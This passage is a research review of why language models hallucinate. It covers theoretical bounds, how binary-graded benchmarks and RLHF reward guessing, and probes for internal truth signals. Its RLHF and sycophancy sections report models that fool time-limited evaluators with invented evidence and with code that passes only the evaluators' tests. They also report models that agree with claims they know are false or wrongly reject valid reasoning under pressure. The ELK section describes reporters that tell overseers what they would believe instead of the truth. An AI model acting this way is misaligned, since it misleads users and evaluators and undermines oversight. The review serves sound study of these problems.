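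For the errors the singleton bound covers, the main experimental test is *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025). In its controlled simulations, the hallucination rate rose from about zero, roughly in a straight line, as the share of facts that appear once grew. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. The effect was largest where many facts appeared only once. Both findings fit the theory, in which errors rise with the singleton rate and can fall only if calibration gets worse. The 2025 formula guarantees no minimum error rate for a training set of this size, about 5,000 examples, so the amounts it subtracts are probably larger than they need to be.

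Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination. They use Kalai and Vempala's original setting, in which facts are a tiny share of all possible statements and every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be a fact. Suppose one unseen statement in a million is true. Then any unseen statement the model produces has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, however the model chose it. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. They prove that a model with any innovation almost certainly hallucinates, calibrated or not. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, since all its training text is true. They also show that more training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. Kalai and Vempala's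 bound ruled out that remedy only under a further assumption.

The result depends heavily on treating all unseen statements alike. That assumption is false for sums, since a model that has learned the rules of addition from examples can produce correct sums it has never seen. The result also counts a statement as a "fact" only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava have shown that a model can't make up arbitrary facts and reliably be right, and that miscalibration helps only if it makes the model stop making them up.

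### Covering the whole language

Other research has examined whether a model can avoid errors and still be able to produce everything that is valid. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan represent valid output as a set of strings, the target language. A learner knows only that the target is in an infinite list of candidate languages. It sees more and more strings, all from the target, and has to produce new strings that also belong to the target.

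Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any such list, there is an algorithm that eventually stops making errors. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that, for most lists, no algorithm can work out which candidate is the target. The new algorithm does not need to identify the target, but it produces a narrower range of strings as it becomes more reliable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether another algorithm could avoid this narrowing.

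Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for most lists, at least for a large class of models that includes those that predict the next token. To see why, suppose the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The learner sees only true statements, and eventually sees each one.

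A learner willing to produce every statement makes no errors if all are true. But if only statement 17 is false, the learner will keep producing it forever, because no amount of true text contradicts it. A more careful learner never produces the lowest-numbered statement it hasn't yet seen. If only 17 is false, statements 1 to 16 eventually all turn up, 17 becomes the lowest one missing, and the learner makes no more errors. But if all the statements are true, this learner always holds back a true one. Every learner will, in some case, either keep producing false statements or always hold back a true one.

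The learner in this example could succeed if it were told which statements are false as well as which are true. It could then assume that everything is true until it came across the false one. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with such negative examples, error-free generation with full coverage is possible for every list of candidates. They suggest that post-training feedback can provide these examples, since people mark some answers as wrong. Pretraining text mostly lacks such labels, although a page that debunks a myth comes close.

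These results are little guide to error rates. They describe what happens as the training text grows without end, and under their definition a model fails if it gives any invalid string a probability above zero. Real models give every token some probability, so they all fail by this standard, whether they err in one answer in a billion or one in two.

Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, relax this standard by studying algorithms that may make errors forever but only at a limited rate. They prove that, at every level of coverage, allowing a higher rate makes generation possible for more collections of languages. This is closer to the trade-off developers face. However, the differences appear only for collections too large to write as a list, even an infinite one. For any collection that can be listed, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. The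 languages that computer programs can recognize can be listed because the programs can, so it isn't clear that these distinctions matter for any system someone might build.

### The argument that every model must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the strongest claim. It defines a hallucination as any output that differs from the single correct output for its input. Its proof uses a diagonal argument, the method Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

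List all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and list all possible questions. Then choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, this might look as follows:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
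| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model in the list now makes at least one error. If answers can be longer than yes or no, one can choose the correct answer to the nth question so that it differs from the answers of the first n models. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument also applies to any model proposed as an exception, because that model can be treated as a list of one.

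The mathematics is correct, but it supports less than the title suggests. The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' outputs, whereas facts such as birthdays and the properties of chemical elements don't depend on what a model outputs. The theorem shows that for each model there is some possible set of correct answers it would fail to match. Xu and colleagues extend this to actual models on the grounds that their formal world "is a part of the real world", but that doesn't show that any of the unavoidable errors concern questions people ask.

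Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice. If the list of questions runs from short to long, the stronger version of the argument guarantees errors by the millionth model only from the millionth question onward. For a model far enough down the list of models, those questions are longer than anything a person would type. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make the general case in a reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They argue that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with language models in practice.

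Xu and colleagues also derive more concrete limits from computing time. Current models run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They therefore can't list all strings of a given length over a two-letter alphabet once that length is large enough. There are more than 10<sup>15</sup> such strings of 50 letters, and each extra letter doubles the number. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, these models must also fail on some cases of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. For some questions in logic, no program gives the right answer every time, however long it runs.

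These limits apply to a person with a computer as much as to a language model. They restrict how many questions a system can answer correctly, but failing to solve a problem produces a falsehood only if the system gives an answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. A calibrated base model that is trained on pairs of coded messages and their solutions but cannot break the code will produce wrong solutions to new messages almost every time, even though "I don't know" would be a valid response to all of them.

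Xu and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. Read literally, their definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else, but they don't insist on that. They also write that their central theorem does not apply to a model that uses a database or a search engine, because such a model gets information about the correct answers from a source other than training examples.

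### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that error is inevitable by describing a simple machine. It uses a database to answer certain questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the machine never outputs a falsehood. A theorem that every possible system makes errors would therefore be false, so each result above must rely on some assumption that this machine does not meet.

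The machine can avoid errors despite the singleton bound because it is badly calibrated. Suppose its database contains every birthday in the training text, 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays are missing, and the source of the text always gives a date. The machine answers those 20% of questions with "I don't know" with full confidence, although the source never gives that answer. This makes $\delta$ equal to 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate of 20% and leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of zero.

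Pretraining makes a base model good at predicting text, and so would discourage it from answering "I don't know" where the writers of its training text knew the answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for an unseen person, the true date adds 5.9 to the loss. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, the true date adds 10.5. A model that gave the dates no probability at all, as the machine does, would have an infinite loss.

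The other results don't rule out this machine, for different reasons. The database only repeats what it contains, so it does not innovate in Das and Srivastava's sense. The calculator produces statements that nobody has stored, but they follow a rule, which Das and Srivastava's assumption excludes. The calculator could also produce new true sums forever, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan require, but the machine covers only a small part of what is true, so it doesn't contradict Kalavasis and colleagues. The machine avoids the diagonal argument by declining to answer.

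Another theorem of Kalai and colleagues sets a minimum error rate for multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain. The minimum applies whether or not the model is calibrated. Their example is a model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". Because the last two words are "out of" in both cases, the model makes the same predictions for both, so it must be wrong at least half the time over the two sentences.

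The results can then be sorted by the systems that they bind:

| Result | Systems it binds | How a system can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Those calibrated to their training text, chiefly base models | Abstaining more often than the text does |
| Innovation (Das and Srivastava) | Any system that states arbitrary facts missing from its data | Keeping to its data |
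| Loss of coverage (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Systems that see only valid examples and must cover everything | Negative examples, or less coverage |
| Multiple-choice bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Systems that must always answer | An option to abstain |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | Systems that must answer from training examples alone | Abstaining, or outside information |
| Missing facts and unsolvable problems | Any system | None, but it can abstain instead of erring |

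Kalai and colleagues write in a heading that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which is slightly too strong even for those models. If every fact of some kind appears many times in the training text, the singleton rate is close to zero, and the bound does not require even a perfectly calibrated base model to make errors of that kind. Still, no system can be right about everything. When a system lacks the information or computing power to find an answer, it has to abstain or risk being wrong.

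In the birthday example, abstaining barely reduces the share of correct answers. The calibrated algorithm guesses for the 20% of people it has never seen, and about one in 365 of those guesses is correct. If it responded "I don't know" instead, its share of correct answers would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, from 80.05% to 80%, and its errors would fall from nearly 20% to none. To do this, a real model would need some way to tell the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't, which a database does by lookup. Its developers would also have to want fewer errors at the expense of a few correct answers, and a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else still gives a higher score to the model that guesses.

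## How later training can reward guessing and pleasing

The singleton bound limits base models. After post-training, an assistant could abstain whenever it doesn't know the answer, but assistants often guess anyway. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title, and DeepSeek also named Harvard as his university instead of Carnegie Mellon. The correct title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and the dissertation dates from 2001.

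Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this makes the model more truthful depends on what earns a high score. Developers base these scores on answer keys and human approval, and either can favor a confident false answer over admitting ignorance.

### The case for guessing on a test

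Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the question asks for someone's birthday, even a random date earns an average of 1/365 of a point. To earn the point, the guess has to be specific, such as "30 September" rather than "some time in autumn".

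Kalai and colleagues prove this in general for binary graders, which score every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. If a test-taker knows the marking scheme but not the answers, abstaining is never its best response, whatever it believes about the answers. Some response other than an abstention must be correct, so at least one answer has a chance above zero of earning the point, while an abstention has none.

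Guessing can raise a model's score a lot on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It will get about 10 more right, for a score of about 70 with about 30 errors. A model that answers the same 60 questions and leaves the rest blank makes no errors but ranks lower, because it scores only 60.

Most of the tests that developers used to compare models in 2025 had binary grading. Kalai and colleagues found it in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and HLE, which consist of hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real programs. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. Admitting ignorance can get some credit there, but the rating instructions suggest that it may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.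 Language models also grade three of the nine binary benchmarks, and they sometimes accept a wrong answer as correct, which slightly raises the expected score from bluffing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding one test that rewards admissions of ignorance would not change much. A single test can stop models from habitually opening answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word barely affects a model's other scores, but a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every benchmark. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

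This argument describes the best strategy for maximizing a test score. It applies to real models if developers choose training methods by their benchmark scores or use the same kind of marking as a training reward. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from these practices. Developers can change the incentive by taking off points for wrong answers.

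### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Right-or-wrong marking also changes the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. Take a group of questions on which the model's favored answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%, with nothing to show which questions are which. Pretraining would lead it to give the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that gives the favored answer with probability $q$ has an expected score of

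$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The average score keeps rising until $q = 1$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives its favored answer. If that answer is right 60% of the time and the alternative is right 40% of the time, a model that samples them at those rates scores 0.52 on average, and one that always gives the favored answer scores 0.6. Training for the score therefore makes the model more accurate but worse calibrated, since it ends up giving a probability of 100% to answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

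In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. In the standard version, the probabilities that give the best balance between score and penalty are

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting probability of answer $a$, $r(a)$ is its expected score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the favored answer in the example gets a probability of 0.92. The penalty softens the overconfidence without removing it.

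OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which fits this account. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Kalai and colleagues say only that models may not stay calibrated after post-training, and they leave open whether existing models abstain when their confidence is low. GPT-4's result is therefore a poor basis for judging current assistants.

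Good calibration wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model's wording can hide its uncertainty. In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that has 70% confidence in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every reply as "The answer is X", a reader who trusts it will believe 15 false answers and have no way to tell which ones were doubtful.

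### Training on human preferences

For many requests there is no answer key, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. A common version gives each output a score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

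Two outputs with equal scores each have an even chance of being picked. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The only information about truth in this process comes from the raters' choices. Suppose raters repeatedly compare a plainly worded correct answer with a polished wrong one. In 30% of the comparisons, the rater can check the facts and picks the correct answer. In the other 70%, the rater can't check and picks the one that reads better. Because raters pick the wrong answer 70% of the time, the reward model learns to score it 0.85 higher, and training pushes the language model toward it, even though no rater knowingly preferred a falsehood. If raters could check 60% of the time, the correct answer would score 0.41 higher.

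DeVilling argues that raters add to the problem by marking down answers that hedge or admit ignorance. In a transcript he gives from October 2024, a user asks a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and the model replies "3:47 PM". When the user objects, the model replies that it can't know the time. DeVilling doesn't measure what raters prefer, and he goes too far when he says that preference signals contain no information about truth. They contain as much as the raters can find out, which is sometimes quite a lot.

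### What happens when raters run out of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They compared how often a model's outputs were correct with how often human evaluators judged them correct, before and after the training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot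 study had checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

For each task, evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. The 35 people who judged the arguments were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computing and electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more money for correct judgments.

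Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved of 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs. They also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

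After the model's training, the evaluators in the first row were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two possible answers by tossing a coin. They don't seem to have made less effort. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

Before training, the model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the evaluator cited its made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read but better at passing the few tests evaluators wrote. One of them passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's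 program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models got better at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment has limits. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and evaluators given an afternoon would surely catch more errors. The reward for programs was a stand-in for human judgment, although it agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Training reinforced whatever earned approval, which is enough to explain more convincing errors, even if the models never represented an evaluator's reaction. The title's "learn to mislead" therefore shouldn't be read as a claim that the models planned to mislead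 anyone.

### Agreeing with the user

A person may also approve of an answer because it agrees with something they said. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it shifts its answers toward what the user seems to believe or want to hear. The HAUNT test, introduced in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), looks for such shifts without an answer key. The model writes true and false statements about a film or book and then checks them. Afterward, the researchers present one of the false statements to it in conversation as if it were true. If the model agrees with a statement it has already identified as false, it is unlikely to be doing so out of ignorance.

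The researchers tried this on five commercial models. Claude resisted strongly, Grok and GPT moderately, and Gemini and DeepSeek weakly. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed, but the differences suggest that developers can do a good deal to reduce sycophancy. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, who led the work at the Rochester Institute of Technology, suggests in WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* that a model may play along with a known lie to please the user. The test can't confirm this, because a base model might play along too. When someone in a written conversation mentions a scene in a film, the next speaker usually assumes that the scene exists. One would have to test the same model before and after preference training to show that the training is to blame.

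A very mild suggestion can be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. In one case from *RAudit* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, correctly calculated a figure of $9,500. A follow-up message praised its math and asked whether the hint 11403 meant that they had missed a setup fee. The model agreed and added an assumed fee to reach that number. Pressure can also make a model too cautious. GPT-3.5 had correctly accepted a piece of reasoning, but after a stern message about standards of evidence, it rejected that reasoning because it couldn't be 100% certain. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

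The tone of an answer can affect how much people trust it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants, who believed they were helping to test a health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a list and got false information in reply. Those who got a more conversational version found it more credible, even when it claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A small warning icon made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information. Nearly half of those who had this option used it.

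However, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that people completing a difficult quiz with a chatbot were modestly better at detecting its hallucinations when it was polite. Politeness and chattiness are different, so the two results can both be right. Neither experiment asked people to choose between two answers, as raters do, so the results bear on preference training only if raters tend to pick the answer they find more credible. That seems likely when they can't check either answer.

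### Where approval and truth agree

Preference training has also made models more truthful in some ways. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Evans, Chua and Lin found that chat models score higher than comparable base models on *TruthfulQA*, which is consistent with those studies.

This is what we would expect if raters reward the truth when they can recognize it. Many raters know that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, and the others can look it up in a minute. Few will notice that a dissertation has the wrong title, or that a tidy argument about a long passage leaves out the paragraph that refutes it. Preference training should remove popular myths fairly well but remove far fewer obscure errors. It could even make obscure errors worse, as it did with Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

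Post-training on example answers poses a separate difficulty when the answers contain facts new to the model. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Zorik Gekhman and others in which such training lowered a model's hallucination rate at first and later raised it. This may be because a model trained to reproduce answers it has no basis for also learns to make other unfounded claims.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeler

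Giving raters more time and better tools would reduce these problems. But a difficulty remains even if every label in the training data is correct. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and is very good at predicting what the vault's camera will show. The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal state. To create training examples, people watch the camera footage and label each case "yes" or "no".

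A reporter could learn to do this by translating what the system represents about the diamond into an answer, or by using the same information to work out what a person watching the footage would believe and answering with that. If people label 1,000 cases and get all of them right, both kinds of reporter will match every label, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart.

The two reporters would disagree if a thief took the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The system might represent both the theft and the screen, because it has to predict what the camera will show. The reporter that translates would answer that the diamond is gone, while the one that predicts people would answer that it is there, because someone watching the footage would believe that.

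Labeling mistakes lead training to favor a reporter that predicts people's judgments over one that tells the truth. If people mislabel 10 of the 1,000 cases, the truthful reporter disagrees with the labels 10 times, while a perfect predictor never does. Checking the labels more carefully removes the predictor's advantage, but training favors the truthful reporter only if the data include cases where an ordinary viewer would be fooled but the label is correct.

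With perfect labels, the outcome would depend on which reporter training finds more easily, and it isn't obvious which that would be. Predicting people requires a detailed model of human judgment, including its errors, but a system trained on human text may already have much of that model. Translation might be simple if the system represents diamonds and theft roughly as people do, and very hard if it doesn't.

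An assistant trained on human ratings is in a similar position. It could learn to give the answer its own information supports or the one a rater would accept, and these differ only where raters are wrong. The thought experiment doesn't show that any current model has learned to do the second. Wen and colleagues' models moved toward what evaluators would accept, but there is no sign that they had the right answers and gave different ones. In the HAUNT test, models went along with statements they had identified as false, but they did so under pressure from a user, which isn't the same as having learned to predict a rater. To settle the question, researchers would need a way to compare a model's answers with its internal representations. That could work only if models represent whether a statement is true separately from whether people would say or believe it.

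## Whether models represent truth apart from likelihood

Training cannot teach a language model to rely on an internal signal of truth if the model has no such signal. A model may well have one, since facts help it predict text, but a signal of likelihood or common belief can look very similar because most true statements that people write down are also likely and widely believed. Researchers therefore need cases where these properties differ. They can separate truth from likelihood fairly easily, since anyone can write a true sentence that is improbable as text, but separating truth from common belief is much harder because researchers themselves rely on accepted facts when they label statements as true.

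### Asking a model about its own answers

The simplest test is to ask a model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had base models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then asked each model whether one of its answers was true or false. P(True) is their name for the probability that the model gives to "True". It differs from the likelihood of the answer itself, which is split among all the ways of wording it.

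When the prompt included 20 examples of answers marked true or false, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The tasks covered trivia, arithmetic, story completion, math word problems and programming. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

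The models were better at comparing answers than at judging a single answer. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated even on *TruthfulQA*, where larger models did not do worse. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. These models were badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. At that temperature, a split of 90% to 10% between two answers becomes about 71% to 29%. Since changing the temperature can't add information, the training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the difference between stronger and weaker answers. The researchers warn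 that more intensive training might cause problems that this adjustment can't fix.

A model that abstains also needs to predict whether it can answer a question before it tries. To train models to do this, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were correct, the model learned to predict a probability of two thirds for that question. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

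AUROC measures how well P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, separates questions the model can usually answer from the rest. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question of the first kind gets a higher P(IK) than one of the second kind, so guessing scores 0.5. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on math word problems and 0.61 on story completion. P(IK) was often badly calibrated on these unfamiliar tasks, usually because it was too low.

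P(IK) could just measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average prediction was 0.463 on the questions that only A could answer and 0.408 on those that only B could answer. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but each model's average was only about six percentage points higher on the questions that it alone could answer.

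Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". If nearly every writer gets a question wrong, a model could give the wrong answer a high P(True) and still look well calibrated across the whole test.

### Reading a model's activations

A model may also contain information that it doesn't report when asked. As text passes through a model's layers, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To look for a signal of truth there, researchers run labeled statements through the model, record the activations at the end of each statement and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels. A linear probe has the form

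$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $x$. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true statements lie farther along it than false ones, researchers speak of a "truth direction".

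In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one topic.

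Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30B. Their probes were right 69% to 88% of the time on the original topics and about 97% of the time on an added set of statements about capitals. They then added negations. If a probe detects truth, it should accept "The earth orbits the sun" and reject "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time:

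| Layer that the probe reads | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training that includes negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The extra training for the last column included the original versions of the facts, along with negated statements about companies. Even so, the probes did only slightly better than chance on negated facts.

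A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would be right only 17% to 19% of the time on the negated facts, so these probes responded to it somewhat. They seem to have combined information about truth with something else, such as how strongly the words in a sentence are associated. "Paris" and "France" are strongly associated even in a sentence that says Paris is not in France.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the likelihood LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For negated versions of the statements, the correlation was −0.63. The model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned likelihood would therefore do well on the original statements and badly on the negated ones.

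Training a probe on both ordinary and negated sentences should help, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the activations contain a signal of strength $a$ that is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. A second signal, of strength $b$, does the same for ordinary sentences but reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on ordinary sentences will use both signals, weighted by their strengths. It scores a true ordinary statement $a^2 + b^2$ and a true negated statement $a^2 - b^2$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, the scores are 5 and −3, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If the training set contains equal numbers of both kinds, the second signal cancels out in the averages, leaving the first.

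Marks and Tegmark did roughly this. Their simplest probe uses the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two kinds of statements have little in common except that each statement is true or false. The signal was less general in smaller models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the activations for number statements grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".

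They also trained a probe on likelihood alone, using nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. This probe was accurate on the Spanish statements, where the correlation between truth and likelihood is 0.95, but worse than chance on sets where likely statements tend to be false. The truth probes must therefore use information other than likelihood. This is the clearest evidence that a model can represent truth and likelihood separately, though it comes from short, uncontroversial statements and a single family of models.

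Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered the negation objection more directly by separating the direction that indicates truth in both affirmative and negated sentences from the one that reverses with negation. They report that their classifier reached 94% accuracy in distinguishing simple true and false statements and 95% on more complex lies. The failure on negation was therefore a fault of the early probes and doesn't show that the models lacked the information.

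### Truth and common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann raise a second objection, which is hard to answer with better training data. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be widely accepted. A probe that learned "true and commonly believed", "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners" could therefore match correct labels as well as one that learned truth, as with the two reporters in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the labelers shared a misconception, a probe for common belief would match their labels better than a probe for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's collection includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable.

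Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No". They train a probe to reduce the loss

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

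where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the activations for the two statements. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.16, and 0.99 and 0.01 give almost zero.

Burns and colleagues often reached over 80% accuracy, slightly better than asking the models directly. But their results varied with the type of model, averaging 84.8% for the best one and 62.1% for GPT-J, the only one they tested that has the same basic design as GPT and LLaMA. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, it was right 50% to 57% of the time. Most of the probes had simply learned which sentence contained a negation.

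The loss does not measure truth, so a probe can reach zero loss with any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide the grammatical difference between the statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge, which may not be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a related criticism.

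Stricter rules of logic wouldn't be enough to identify truth either. For any statement, the probability that it is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't add up to 1. A signal of this property can therefore satisfy the consistency requirement as well as a signal of truth can. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

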